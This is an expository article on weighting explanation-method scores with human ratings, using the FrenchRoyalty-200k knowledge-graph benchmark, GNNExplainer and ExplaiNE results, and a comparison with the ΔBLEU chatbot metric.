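# Using Human Ratings to Weight Candidate Explanations When Scoring Explanation Methods

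## Background: predictions that have several correct explanations

An explanation method is an algorithm that takes a trained machine-learning model and one of its predictions and returns what the prediction was based on, such as a few words of a text or a few facts in a database. To compare two explanation methods, researchers usually check each one's output against a ground-truth explanation, which the makers of the test count as correct. This works well enough when only one explanation is correct, but often several are, and people find some much clearer than others. One response is to have people rate each candidate explanation and use the ratings as weights, so that a method earns more credit for returning a clearer one.

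*User Scored Evaluation of Non-Unique Explanations*, a 2021 paper by Nicholas Halliwell, Fabien Gandon and Freddy Lecue of the French research institute Inria, introduced FrenchRoyalty-200k, a dataset of French royal family trees with several ground-truth explanations for the same prediction. The researchers knew of no earlier dataset of this kind. Families were a practical choice because, as Halliwell (2022) points out in *Evaluating Explanations of Relational Graph Convolutional Network Link Predictions on Knowledge Graphs*, nobody needs special knowledge to follow an explanation about parents and brothers.

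### Knowledge graphs and link prediction

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, predicate and object. *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example (Mikhail Baryshnikov, educated_at, Vaganova Academy). The dancer and the school are entities, which can be drawn as two points joined by an arrow labeled with the predicate. Even the largest knowledge graphs are missing some facts. Link prediction is the task of guessing a missing triple from those already present. For example, if Baryshnikov studied at the Vaganova Academy, he probably also lived in Russia.

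Schlichtkrull and colleagues designed the relational graph convolutional network (RGCN) for this task. It represents every entity by a vector (a list of numbers) and updates the vectors in layers. In each layer, the network multiplies each neighbour's vector by a matrix for the predicate linking the two entities, so a parent and a spouse contribute in different ways. It then adds up the results, plus a contribution from the entity's own old vector, to get the new one. A second layer brings in the neighbours of neighbours. A scoring function called DistMult then rates any possible triple by multiplying its subject, predicate and object vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The network trains on real triples and corrupted copies, in which a random entity has replaced the subject or the object, and learns to score the real ones higher.

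This procedure contains no statements about families that a user could look up, so finding out why the network predicted a particular link requires a separate tool. DistMult also ignores the direction of a link. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so an RGCN with this scoring function gives "Louis XIV is the parent of Marie Anne" exactly the same score as "Marie Anne is the parent of Louis XIV".

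### Two methods for explaining a predicted link

The French royalty benchmark compares two such tools. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) searches for a small part of the graph that is enough to preserve the prediction. It assigns a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for every link that could have influenced the prediction. It weakens each link according to its number, runs the network on the weakened graph, and adjusts the mask step by step to keep the original prediction as probable as possible. A penalty on the sum of the mask pushes down the numbers for links the prediction doesn't need. Finally, the algorithm discards the links with low values and returns the rest. When the prediction is itself a link, the algorithm learns one mask for each of the two entities it connects.

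*ExplaiNE* (Kang, Lijffijt and De Bie, 2019) explains a predicted link by estimating how far its probability would fall if an existing link were weaker. It calculates a derivative, the rate at which the probability of a link between entities *i* and *j* changes with the strength of an existing link between *i* and *k*. The existing links with the largest positive derivatives serve as the explanation. The method uses derivatives because deleting a link and recomputing all the vectors is slow, and the new vectors can settle into a quite different arrangement for reasons that have little to do with the deleted link. In a friendship network of 34 karate club members, for example, it explains a predicted friendship by picking out the existing friends who pull the two members' vectors closer together.

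Neither calculation has a term for clarity. If three different sets of links would each be enough to preserve a prediction, GNNExplainer's penalty favours a small set, but its objective doesn't otherwise determine which one it returns. ExplaiNE rates links one at a time, and to save computation its fast version considers only links that touch *i*. The second link in a chain from *i* through *k* to *j* does not touch *i*, so that version cannot return the whole chain.

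The tests that accompanied the two methods did not reveal this. Ying and colleagues planted shapes, such as five-node "houses", in artificial graphs and trained a network to tell which position each node held in a shape. The links of the planted shape were then the one correct explanation. Kang and colleagues had no ground truth. According to Gandon, Halliwell and Lecue, in *Evaluation d'explications pour la prédiction de liens dans les graphes de connaissances*, one of Kang and colleagues' tests measured how far the genres of a recommended film overlapped with those of the top five explanations. It is hard to see how a good result on that test would apply to a family tree. Progress towards a common standard has also been slow. Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, still complain that the field lacks formal definitions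 and consistent evaluations.

### Ground truth from family rules

Halliwell, Gandon and Lecue took their ground truth from logic. They count a set of facts as an explanation of a triple if the triple follows from those facts by a rule. The rule for grandparents is

hasGrandparent(X, Y) ← hasParent(X, P) and hasParent(P, Y)

or in words: Y is a grandparent of X if Y is a parent of X's parent P. A semantic reasoner, which is a program that applies rules of this kind to a knowledge graph, searches for triples that fit the right-hand side. Whenever it finds a fit, it adds the triple on the left to the graph and records the triples that fired the rule. Halliwell, Gandon and Lecue (2021), in *A Simplified Benchmark for Non-ambiguous Explanations of Knowledge Graph Link Prediction*, work through the case of Princess Marie Anne, a daughter of Louis XIV. The graph contains (Princess Marie Anne, hasParent,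 Louis XIV) and (Louis XIV, hasParent, Anne of Austria). From these the reasoner derives (Princess Marie Anne, hasGrandparent, Anne of Austria). The derived triple becomes something for the RGCN to predict, and the two recorded triples become the answer that an explanation method ought to return.

That paper describes two datasets, Royalty-20k and Royalty-30k, with 20,080 and 30,734 triples. The first covers spouses, successors and predecessors, and the second covers spouses, parents and grandparents. The researchers note that a succession to the throne could be explained by the reverse fact about the predecessor or, in some cases, by the fact that the predecessor was the successor's parent, and that both explanations could be correct. To avoid this ambiguity, they wrote a single rule for each predicate they wanted to explain, so that every triple that needs explaining in either dataset has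 exactly one ground-truth explanation.

Mistakes are easy to identify when a prediction has only one correct explanation. The only accepted explanation of (Albert III, Count of Everstein, hasSpouse, Richeza of Poland) is the same marriage with the names reversed. ExplaiNE instead returned Richeza's marriage to Alfonso VIII of Leon and Castile, which has the right predicate but the wrong husband. GNNExplainer returned too many triples. On the grandparent triples, it had perfect recall, meaning that it always returned both correct triples, but its precision, the share of returned triples that were correct, was only 0.067.

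FrenchRoyalty-200k drops the restriction to one explanation. The researchers took the facts from DBpedia, a knowledge graph drawn from Wikipedia, and wrote several rules for each of six predicates. *A Simplified Benchmark for Ambiguous Explanations of Knowledge Graph Link Prediction*, by Halliwell, Gandon and Lecue, reports three possible explanations for a spouse, seven for a brother, seven for a sister, six for a grandparent, and nine for a child and a parent. If the nine applies to each of the last two, the total is 41. These figures count rules, and a particular triple has only the explanations whose facts are in the graph. One rule can apply twice to the same triple, for instance through a shared mother and again through a shared father.

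The rules are either *logical derivations* or *partial explanations*. A logical derivation always holds. For example, if Louis XIV is a parent of Marie Anne, then Marie Anne is a child of Louis XIV. A partial explanation needs further information, usually gender, before its conclusion follows. Two people who share a parent are siblings or half-siblings, but neither is necessarily a brother, so applying such a rule freely would add false brother relationships to the graph. Halliwell and colleagues therefore apply a partial rule only when its conclusion is already in the graph, so that it adds an alternative explanation but no new facts. This loosens the standard of correctness, because a partial explanation gives a reason for a fact already known on other grounds, and that reason alone would not be enough to derive the fact. An explanation method cannot simply add the missing gender, because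 all six predicates are family relationships and no triple states a person's gender outright.

The dataset's size is less clear than its name suggests. Gandon and colleagues describe a knowledge graph of more than 200,000 triples with its possible explanations and their scores. Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2025) include the same dataset in *GRAINSACK*, a software library for testing explanation methods, and count 12,357 triples, 2,125 entities and six predicates. The two figures can hardly be counts of the same thing, because 200,000 separate facts about 2,125 people would average about 94 per person, far more than anyone's parents, grandparents, siblings, spouses and children could account for. My guess is that the larger number perhaps includes the triples stored inside the explanations, with many repeats. The figure of 12,357 is more believable as the number of distinct facts.

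Barile and colleagues also include two newer datasets, FRUNI (artificial students) and FTREE (artificial family trees). Hand-written rules supply the explanations there too. Nobody rated these explanations, and the library treats each one as valuable because it comes from a sound rule.

### Why exact matching is a poor score

Princess Marie Anne's case shows how scoring can go wrong when a prediction has several correct explanations. Suppose the graph also contains the two parent facts in reverse form, (Louis XIV, hasChild, Princess Marie Anne) and (Anne of Austria, hasChild, Louis XIV). Each step of the chain can then be stated in two ways, which makes four complete explanations of why Anne of Austria is Marie Anne's grandmother. If the benchmark accepts only the version with two hasParent triples, an explanation method that returns the two hasChild triples would score zero even though its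 explanation is correct.

Partial credit for overlap does not fix this. The earlier Royalty datasets use Jaccard similarity, the number of triples that the returned and correct explanations share, divided by the number of distinct triples in either. The two hasChild triples still score zero. A mixed answer, with hasParent for the first step and hasChild for the second, is as complete a proof as the official one, but it scores one third because the two explanations share only one of three distinct triples.

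Pooling the triples from all the correct explanations creates a different problem. The pool here has four triples. A method that returns the two hasParent triples gets a precision of 1 but a recall of one half, because it leaves out facts the explanation didn't need. Another method might return (Princess Marie Anne, hasParent, Louis XIV) and (Louis XIV, hasChild, Princess Marie Anne). It gets the same precision and recall, although it states one fact twice and doesn't mention Anne of Austria.

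Halliwell sensibly recommends keeping the explanations separate and comparing a returned explanation with each of them. But if a perfect match with any of them earns full marks, every accepted explanation is worth the same. One roundabout explanation is that Marie Anne has a brother whose grandmother is Anne of Austria. This is only a partial explanation, because half-siblings need not share both grandmothers, and most readers would find it a strange answer next to "her father's mother". Yet a method could return explanations like this every time and get a perfect score. Halliwell and colleagues object that such a score could mislead practitioners into thinking the explanations were good, so they ask people to rate each explanation and build the ratings into the score.

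Ratings measure what people think of an explanation, a standard that the reasoner does not have. The research literature separates this standard from accuracy about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people, and "faithfulness" to mean how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning.

Work on graph networks does not always use these meanings. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) defines plausibility as how well an explanation recovers a ground-truth pattern, so a method could score high on plausibility without anyone looking at its output. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, uses the older meaning and adds that correct explanations are rarely known outside artificial data, which makes faithfulness much harder to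 establish than plausibility. The royal family trees are real data with known correct explanations, but those explain why one person is another's grandmother, and the network may have predicted the link from something else.

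## How ratings become weights in a score

### From 42 people to one weight per rule

Halliwell, Gandon and Lecue collected their ratings in a survey. According to Halliwell, respondents saw all the possible explanations for each of the six predicates, such as hasSpouse or hasGrandparent, and rated how intuitive each one was. Forty-two people of 11 nationalities took part, some with a computer science background and some without.

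The respondents rated rules, and a rule's rating applies to every explanation that the rule produces. For example, they rated the idea of explaining a grandmother as a parent's parent just once, and the resulting weight applies to Princess Marie Anne and everyone else in the graph. This keeps the survey small. If there are 41 rules and every respondent rated all of them, the benchmark is based on 1,722 ratings.

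Rating individual answers takes far more work. *Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?* (2026), a study from the German National Library, tested software that suggests subject terms for books. Librarians rated the suggestions over three years but could cover only six methods and the top five suggestions from each. The study divided the 4,651 test documents among the methods so that no librarian would see the same document twice. Adding a seventh method would require new ratings for any suggestion the librarians hadn't already judged. With the royal families, by contrast, a researcher can score a new explanation method using the old weights. However, all explanations from one rule get the same weight, even if one names famous kings and another names people few readers have heard of.

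Halliwell and colleagues turned ratings into weights by averaging the scores for each rule, normalizing the averages to lie between 0 and 1, and rounding them to the nearest tenth. Their two-page paper doesn't give the original scale or the normalizing formula, and different formulas can produce different weights. Suppose people rated on a scale from 1 to 5 and one rule had an average of 3.4. Dividing by 5 gives 0.68, which rounds to 0.7. Subtracting 1 and then dividing by 4, so that the scale runs from 0 to 1, gives 0.6. If the lowest average for any rule was 2.2 and the highest was 4.6, rescaling that range to run from 0 to 1 gives 0.5. This last formula would also give the lowest-rated rule a weight of exactly 0, so a method that returned that rule's explanation would earn no more credit than one that returned random facts, even though the explanation is correct.

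Rounding leaves only 11 possible weights for about 41 rules, so many rules must share a weight. Normalized averages of 0.76 and 0.84 both round to 0.8, while 0.74 rounds to 0.7 even though it is closer to 0.76 than 0.84 is.

Barile and colleagues later made the scale even coarser for their GRAINSACK library. They divided the same ratings into three classes by quantile, so the cut-off points depend on how the ratings are distributed. The classes have the values 1 (very intuitive), 0 (somewhat intuitive) and -1 (not intuitive). An explanation rated 0.6 could fall in the bottom class if most of the others were rated higher. It would then get -1, the value the library otherwise uses for useless or misleading explanations, even though the original benchmark gives it more than half of the maximum score.

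### Precision and recall with graded relevance

The formulas that use these weights come from research on search engines. An ordinary test of a search engine treats each document as either relevant or irrelevant to a request, and precision and recall count the relevant ones. Järvelin and Kekäläinen, in *IR evaluation methods for retrieving highly relevant documents*, objected that such a test gives highly relevant documents and fairly relevant ones equal credit. They write in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance* (2002) that in TREC, a series of search-engine tests, a single sentence on the topic was enough to make a document relevant.

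Their collection of newspaper articles shows how much this could matter. Two journalists and two information specialists graded articles from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the topic is the article's main theme). For 30 requests, the collection had 366 highly relevant articles, 700 fairly relevant ones, and 857 that mentioned the topic only in passing. A yes-or-no test with a low threshold gives the 857 passing mentions the same weight as the 366 highly relevant articles.

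Kekäläinen and Järvelin (2002), in *Using graded relevance assessments in IR evaluation*, put the grades directly into precision and recall. Each item has a relevance weight, here between 0 and 1, and the formulas are:

generalized precision = total weight of the returned items ÷ number of returned items

generalized recall = total weight of the returned items ÷ total weight of all relevant items

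For example, suppose a search returns three articles with weights of 1, 0.3 and 0, and misses one article with a weight of 0.7. The returned articles have a total weight of 1.3, and all four have a total weight of 2. Precision is 1.3 ÷ 3, or 0.43, and recall is 1.3 ÷ 2, or 0.65. If every weight is either 0 or 1, the formulas give ordinary precision and recall.

For explanations, the returned items are triples, and the ratings supply their weights. Gandon and colleagues combine the two measures into a generalized F1, which is their harmonic mean: twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a method with very poor precision can't make up for it with high recall. With the formulas above, it simplifies to:

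generalized F1 = 2 × total weight of the returned items ÷ (number of returned items + total weight of all relevant items)

The benchmark also includes max-Jaccard, a measure that ignores the ratings. It calculates the Jaccard similarity between the returned explanation and each correct explanation, and keeps the highest result. A method gets 1 if its explanation exactly matches any correct explanation, regardless of how people rated it.

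Applying these formulas to explanations instead of documents creates some difficulties. A relevant article is useful by itself, but half of a chain of facts may explain nothing. For example, knowing that Louis XIV was Marie Anne's father does not tell anyone who her grandmother was. Recall also suits explanations less well than documents. A reader who wants everything on a topic loses something with each missed article, but a reader who has one good explanation of a family link has little use for eight more. Generalized recall still lowers the score for omitting them.

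### How a half-wrong answer can beat a correct one

Suppose a prediction has two correct explanations. One is a single triple, *a*, with a weight of 0.9. The other needs two triples, *b* and *c*, and people found it less clear, so each of its triples has a weight of 0.4. The total weight of all relevant triples is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.7.

Method A returns {*b*, *c*}, a complete and correct explanation, and its returned weight is 0.8. Method B returns {*a*, *d*}, where *d* is irrelevant and has a weight of 0. Method B's returned weight is 0.9. The table adds two other possible answers.

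| Returned triples | Generalized precision | Generalized recall | Generalized F1 | Max-Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {*b*, *c*} (method A) | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 1 |
| {*a*, *d*} (method B) | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| {*a*} | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1 |
| {*a*, *b*, *c*} | 0.57 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Method B gets a higher weighted score than method A, although half of its answer is irrelevant. Max-Jaccard puts them the other way round.

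The weighted result has some justification, because method B's answer contains a complete, clear explanation and a reader might ignore the extra fact. But someone who needs an explanation may not know which fact to ignore. The precision formula also uses only the weights of individual triples. If *a* were just the first half of a two-step explanation with a weight of 0.9, method B's precision would still be 0.45, even though its answer would explain nothing.

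Method A wins when *b* and *c* each weigh more than 0.45, because together they then outweigh *a*. A small difference in the ratings, one step up on the rounded scale from 0.4 to 0.5, is therefore enough to reverse the order.

In the last row, returning every relevant triple gives the highest F1, ahead of returning *a* alone, because recall rises from 0.53 to 1. This result is stranger, since the single clear fact is surely the better answer for a person who wants to know why the model made its prediction.

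### Results on the royal family trees

Halliwell and colleagues trained one RGCN on the full dataset and scored the explanations that ExplaiNE and GNNExplainer gave for its predictions. In the table below, precision, recall and F1 are the generalized versions.

| Predicate | ExplaiNE precision | ExplaiNE recall | ExplaiNE F1 | ExplaiNE max-Jaccard | GNNExplainer precision | GNNExplainer recall | GNNExplainer F1 | GNNExplainer max-Jaccard |
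|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 0.138 | 0.221 | 0.165 | 0.133 | 0.071 | 0.106 | 0.083 | 0.066 |
| Brother | 0.250 | 0.263 | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.174 | 0.192 | 0.180 | 0.200 |
| Sister | 0.194 | 0.214 | 0.200 | 0.237 | 0.117 | 0.142 | 0.126 | 0.151 |
| Grandparent | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.145 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.102 |
| Child | 0.166 | 0.207 | 0.180 | 0.187 | 0.109 | 0.125 | 0.114 | 0.125 |
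| Parent | 0.182 | 0.222 | 0.195 | 0.225 | 0.091 | 0.102 | 0.095 | 0.120 |
| Full data | 0.173 | 0.200 | 0.182 | 0.174 | 0.110 | 0.121 | 0.114 | 0.110 |

ExplaiNE scored higher than GNNExplainer for every predicate and on every measure. On the full data, its generalized F1 was 1.60 times as high (0.182 against 0.114), and its max-Jaccard was 1.58 times as high (0.174 against 0.110). So the ratings did not change which method scored higher, and they barely changed the ratio between the scores.

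With only two methods, there was only one ranking to overturn. A comparison of more methods might turn out differently. Järvelin and Kekäläinen report that in tests of search engines, both the relative standing of techniques and the statistical significance of the differences between them can vary with the relevance scale.

Generalized F1 is slightly higher than max-Jaccard on the full data, even though it marks down unintuitive explanations. One likely reason is that the two measures treat partial matches differently. If a method returns two triples and one of them belongs to a two-triple explanation, ordinary F1 is one half but Jaccard similarity is only one third. Under the search-engine formulas, low weights can also raise a score, because missing a low-rated triple lowers recall only slightly. In the invented example, {*a*} gets an F1 of 0.67, but it would get only 0.50 if every weight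 were 1. Comparing the two columns therefore does not isolate the effect of the ratings. A fairer comparison would use the same F1 with every weight set to 1, which the table doesn't include.

The F1 figures also differ from the harmonic means of the average precision and recall beside them. For spouses, ExplaiNE's precision of 0.138 and recall of 0.221 would give an F1 of 0.170, but the reported F1 is 0.165. Halliwell and colleagues probably calculated F1 for each prediction and averaged the results, as *Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?* averages the F1 scores of individual documents.

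#### What the grandparent figures suggest about the formula

For grandparents, precision and recall are identical to three decimal places for both methods. This is unlikely under the search-engine formulas, which divide the same returned weight by two different numbers. The results match only if the number of returned triples equals the total weight of all relevant triples. That total depends on the ratings and on how many alternative explanations a prediction has.

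A remark by Halliwell and colleagues also supports this. They write that both precision and recall stop a method from getting a high score by returning only unintuitive explanations. Precision does this, but the search-engine version of recall does not. If a prediction's only explanation has two triples with a weight of 0.3 each, a method that returns both gets a recall of 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1.

The researchers most likely compared the returned triples with one correct explanation at a time and multiplied ordinary precision and recall by that explanation's weight. This would explain the identical figures, because the explanations of Marie Anne's grandmother described earlier all have two triples, and ordinary precision and recall are equal if the method also returns two. It would also determine which weight to use for a triple that belongs to several explanations. For example, the fact that Louis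 XIV is Marie Anne's parent could be part of both a clear explanation and a clumsy one, and it would take the weight of whichever one was being compared.

In the invented example, this version gives method A an F1 of 0.40. Method B has a precision of one half and a recall of 1 against the explanation {*a*}, so its ordinary F1 is two thirds and its weighted F1 is 0.60. Method B's half-wrong answer now leads by 0.20 instead of about 0.05. But a method no longer gains by returning everything, since {*a*} scores 0.90 and {*a*, *b*, *c*} scores only 0.45.

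If this is the right formula, the grandparent figures also show that the two methods rarely found a whole chain. A complete match adds 1 to the max-Jaccard total and at most 1 to the F1 total. A half match adds one third to the Jaccard total and at most one half to the F1 total. For GNNExplainer, F1 (0.129) is higher than max-Jaccard (0.102), and only half matches can produce a gap in that direction. The two scores imply that at least 16% of its answers were half matches and at most about 5% were complete matches. The same calculation for ExplaiNE gives at most about 8% complete matches. A figure this low would be expected from ExplaiNE's fast version, which cannot return both steps of a chain.

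#### Which explanations the methods chose

Halliwell and colleagues also examined the errors and found that neither method always targeted the highest-rated explanation. Both tended to return explanations with the most common ratings. Gandon and colleagues add that the methods' output sometimes matched only part of a lower-rated explanation.

We would expect this from methods that have no information about the ratings. A method that picks among the correct explanations at random will most often return the most common kind, so its weighted score depends heavily on which rules happen to apply in this graph. Suppose a prediction has one explanation with a weight of 0.9 and three with a weight of 0.4. A random choice among the four scores 0.525 on average. With three explanations at 0.9 and one at 0.4, a random choice averages 0.775, without being any better at finding clear explanations. The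 benchmark has no such random baseline, so it is hard to tell whether ExplaiNE or GNNExplainer favors explanations that people find intuitive at all.

### Why a perfect answer can score below 1

An answer that exactly matches the ground truth scores 1 on ordinary precision and recall, but usually scores less when the triples are weighted. Generalized precision is the average weight of the returned triples, so it can't be higher than the highest weight among them. If the only correct explanation of a prediction has a weight of 0.4, a method that returns exactly that explanation gets a precision of 0.4. The search-engine version of recall can lower the score further. In the invented example, {*a*} is the best possible answer, but its recall is 0.53 because it leaves out an unnecessary alternative.

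ExplaiNE's score of 0.182 is therefore not 18.2% of a perfect method's score. If the best available explanations had an average weight of 0.7, for instance, a perfect method would score 0.7, and ExplaiNE's score would be about 26% of that.

Järvelin and Kekäläinen solved a similar problem for search engines by dividing the score at each position in a ranked list by the best possible score at that position, so a perfect list gets 1 throughout. Suppose the first five documents have grades of 3, 2, 3, 0 and 0. The running totals are 3, 5, 8, 8 and 8. If the collection contains enough good documents, the best possible list might begin 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, with running totals of 3, 6, 9, 11 and 13. Dividing the first set of totals by the second gives 1, 0.83, 0.89, 0.73 and 0.62.

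Järvelin and Kekäläinen build the ideal from all the relevant documents for a request, including those the engine missed. An older measure, the sliding ratio, used only the documents the engine returned, so the ideal could shift as the list grew longer.

The equivalent for family trees would be to divide by the weight of the best-rated explanation whose facts are in the graph. With the version of the formula that compares one explanation at a time, method A's score would rise from 0.40 to 0.44, method B's from 0.60 to 0.67, and that of the answer {*a*} from 0.90 to 1. Method B would still score higher than method A, because dividing both scores by the same number doesn't change their order.

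With this correction, though, a method gets full marks for returning the best available explanation, even if that explanation has a weight of only 0.3 and most people found it unclear. The divided score measures how well a method chose from the available explanations, while the undivided score comes closer to measuring how clear the chosen explanation was. It would make sense to report both.

Another option is to report results for each grade separately. Järvelin and Kekäläinen also calculated precision and recall for each grade of relevance. They compared queries that simply listed words with queries that grouped the words by concept, and the grouped queries were the most effective at finding highly relevant articles. For explanations, a benchmark could report how often a method returned a complete explanation with a weight of at least 0.8, and how often it returned one with a weight of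 0.3 or less. These figures are easier to interpret than an F1 of 0.182, and they would prevent a clear but half-wrong answer from being counted as better than a complete one.

### Why scores for different predicates are hard to compare

ExplaiNE's generalized F1 is 0.253 for brothers and 0.165 for spouses. If people gave higher ratings to the rules about brothers, that alone would raise the highest possible score and could produce a gap like this, so we can't conclude from these scores alone that ExplaiNE is better at explaining brothers.

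The ratings can't explain the whole difference between brothers and spouses, because max-Jaccard ignores them and is also higher for brothers (0.270 against 0.133). There are seven possible explanations for a brother and only three for a spouse, so an answer about a brother has more chances to overlap with one of them by luck. The length of the explanations also matters. A single triple can explain a marriage, namely the same marriage with the names reversed. If a method returns that triple along with an irrelevant one, its recall is twice its precision. ExplaiNE's recall for spouses is also higher than its precision (0.221 against 0.138).

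The network's accuracy also varied by predicate, from 0.786 for spouses to 0.878 for brothers. GNNExplainer's F1 scores rank the six predicates in the same order as the network's accuracy does, except that sisters and grandparents are swapped. Six predicates are too few to prove much, but the pattern raises a question that Halliwell also asks, which is whether a bad explanation comes from the explanation method or from the network having learned poor vectors for the entities. Halliwell gave both methods the same vectors, which rules out the vectors as the cause of a difference between the methods, but not as the cause of a difference between predicates such as brothers and spouses.

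The order of the predicates also depends on the measure. For GNNExplainer, the grandparent predicate ranks second on generalized F1 but fifth on max-Jaccard. This could be because the grandparent rules have high ratings, or because there are many half matches, which score higher on F1 than on Jaccard. Dividing by the best possible score would remove the effect of the ratings. Removing the effect of chance overlaps would also require a separate random baseline for each predicate.

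## Testing whether weighting improves a score

ExplaiNE scored higher than GNNExplainer with and without the ratings, so the results on the royal family trees don't show whether the weights improved the score. Testing this would require a second round of ratings, in which people judge the explanations that the two methods returned. The weights improve the score if the weighted score matches these new judgements more closely than the same score with every weight set to 1.

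The new ratings have to come from different people than the ratings used to set the weights. Otherwise one group's quirks would affect both the weighted score and the ratings it is tested against, and this would look like agreement. The unweighted score has to be tested against the new ratings too, because any score that separates right answers from wrong ones will match human ratings to some extent.

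Halliwell and colleagues do not report testing whether weighting improves a score. Gandon and colleagues mention validating the approach, by which they mean running explanation methods on the dataset. This shows that the score can distinguish two methods, but not that it ranks the better one higher. Halliwell's remaining plans for the thesis covered the network's vectors and a comparison with rule-based methods, but included no further ratings.

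The missing test matters most for answers that are partly wrong. In the invented example, method B's half-wrong answer scored higher than method A's correct one. The 42 respondents rated only explanations that the rules produce, so nobody has judged an answer like method B's.

### ΔBLEU: an earlier weighted score for chatbot replies

In *ΔBLEU*, Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015) tested whether weighting improved a score for chatbot replies. They adapted BLEU, a machine translation score based on the n-grams (single words and short word sequences) that a system's output shares with reference texts. For each length *n*, BLEU calculates a precision by dividing the number of matching n-grams by the number of n-grams in the output. It then combines these precisions and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. Conversation is hard to score this way because a message has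 a huge number of acceptable replies.

ΔBLEU gives every reference reply a weight between −1 and +1 and changes the precision to:

pₙ = Σᵢ Σ_g max_{j: g in rᵢⱼ} [wᵢⱼ × #g(hᵢ, rᵢⱼ)] ÷ Σᵢ Σ_g maxⱼ [wᵢⱼ × #g(hᵢ)]

Here hᵢ is the system's reply to message *i*, rᵢⱼ is the *j*-th reference for that message, and wᵢⱼ is that reference's weight. The sums run over all messages and over the n-grams *g* in each reply. #g(hᵢ) is the number of times *g* occurs in the reply, and #g(hᵢ, rᵢⱼ) is the smaller of its counts in the reply and the reference. The formula gives each matching n-gram the weight of the highest-weighted reference that contains it, then divides the total by what the reply would have scored if every n-gram had matched the highest-weighted reference for that message.

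Suppose a message has two references, "i love thunder" with a weight of 0.9 and "the snow is cold" with a weight of −0.7. A system replies "the snow is pretty". Three of its four words occur in a reference, so BLEU's single-word precision is 0.75. But all three occur only in the bad reference. Under ΔBLEU they earn 3 × −0.7 = −2.1, "pretty" earns nothing, and the maximum is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, which makes the precision −0.58. A reply that matched nothing would get 0, so resembling a bad reference is worse than resembling none. (BLEU takes logarithms of its precisions, and a negative number has none, so the sums need to cover enough replies to come out positive.)

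If every weight is 1, ΔBLEU is the same as BLEU. A system gets a score of 1 if it always matches the best reference, because the formula divides by the best available weight. The royal family score does not include this division.

### The validation

Galley and colleagues began with 29 million Twitter exchanges and selected 2,114 good ones as test items. For each item, a search program found 15 replies from similar exchanges. The researchers added the original reply and the message itself, as if the chatbot had repeated it. Five raters scored each reference on a five-point scale, and the researchers converted the scores to weights from −1 to +1. For example, a remark about the weather in Russia got −0.7 as a reply to "aww, i can imagine their disappointment". With 17 references per item, the study collected about 180,000 ratings, roughly a hundred times as many as the royal family survey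 could have collected.

The researchers then collected a separate set of ratings for replies from seven systems: a translation-style chatbot, four variants of it, a neural network and a random baseline. Five raters judged each reply, and comparing the systems in 12 pairs took about 126,000 ratings. The researchers left out systems that answer by retrieving an old tweet, because such a system could return a reply that raters had already scored as a reference. The two sets of ratings would then agree simply because they covered the same reply.

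For each pair of systems, the researchers took blocks of 100 replies and calculated the difference in automatic score and the difference in average human rating. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two sets of differences. This correlation compares rank orders and runs from −1 to 1.

| References | BLEU | ΔBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Original reply only | 0.260 | 0.280 |
| Weight of 0.6 or more | 0.343 | 0.405 |
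| All | 0.318 | 0.484 |

ΔBLEU with all the references reached 0.484 (95% confidence interval 0.415 to 0.546), while BLEU's best result was 0.343 (0.265 to 0.416). The intervals barely overlap. BLEU's best result also depended on the ratings, because the researchers used them to drop the poor references.

The middle row isolates the effect of the weights, because both scores use the same references. The gain there is only 0.062, and the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.265 to 0.416 and 0.331 to 0.474), so the gain could be due to chance.

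The rest of the gain came from restoring the lower-rated references, which raised ΔBLEU's correlation and lowered BLEU's. BLEU gives full credit for matching any reference, so adding poor references lets poor replies score higher. ΔBLEU gives little credit for such a match or subtracts from the score, so poor references help it identify poor replies. According to Galley and colleagues, negative weights made only a small difference because most references had positive weights. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving only partial credit for matching mediocre references.

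*υBLEU* (Tsuta, Yoshinaga and Toyoda, 2020) tested ΔBLEU on 300 single replies in Japanese. ΔBLEU's correlation with individual raters ranged from 0.300 to 0.366. The correlation for BLEU with several references ranged from 0.138 to 0.257 with references found by Galley and colleagues' method, and from 0.181 to 0.333 with a better search. Human raters correlated with each other at 0.628 to 0.773. ΔBLEU again did better than BLEU, but this test was less independent, because four of the six people who rated the replies had also rated the references.

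### Why the correlations depend on blocks of 100

*On the Use of Linguistic Features for the Evaluation of Generative Dialogue* (Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz, 2021) reports that ΔBLEU's correlation for single replies in the original test was below 0.1. This is unsurprising because a good reply may share no words with any of the 17 references, and a bad one may share several by luck.

The correlation rises with blocks of 100 because each block comes from a single pair of systems, and averaging preserves the overall difference between those two systems. Averaging reduces chance variation, but it also shrinks the real differences between replies, so if each block were a random mixture from all the systems, the correlation would stay about the same.

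An example with invented numbers shows how much averaging over blocks of replies can raise the correlation between an automatic score and human ratings. Suppose that, for both measures, the difference between two systems on one reply has a part that is constant for that pair, with a variance of 1, and a part that depends on the reply, with a variance of 99. Suppose also that the score and the ratings have a correlation of 0.9 on the constant part and 0.05 on the other. For single replies, the overall correlation is (0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 99) ÷ 100, or 0.06. Averaging over blocks of 100 replies shrinks the variance of the second part to 0.99, and the correlation becomes (0.9 + 0.05 × 0.99) ÷ 1.99, or 0.48.

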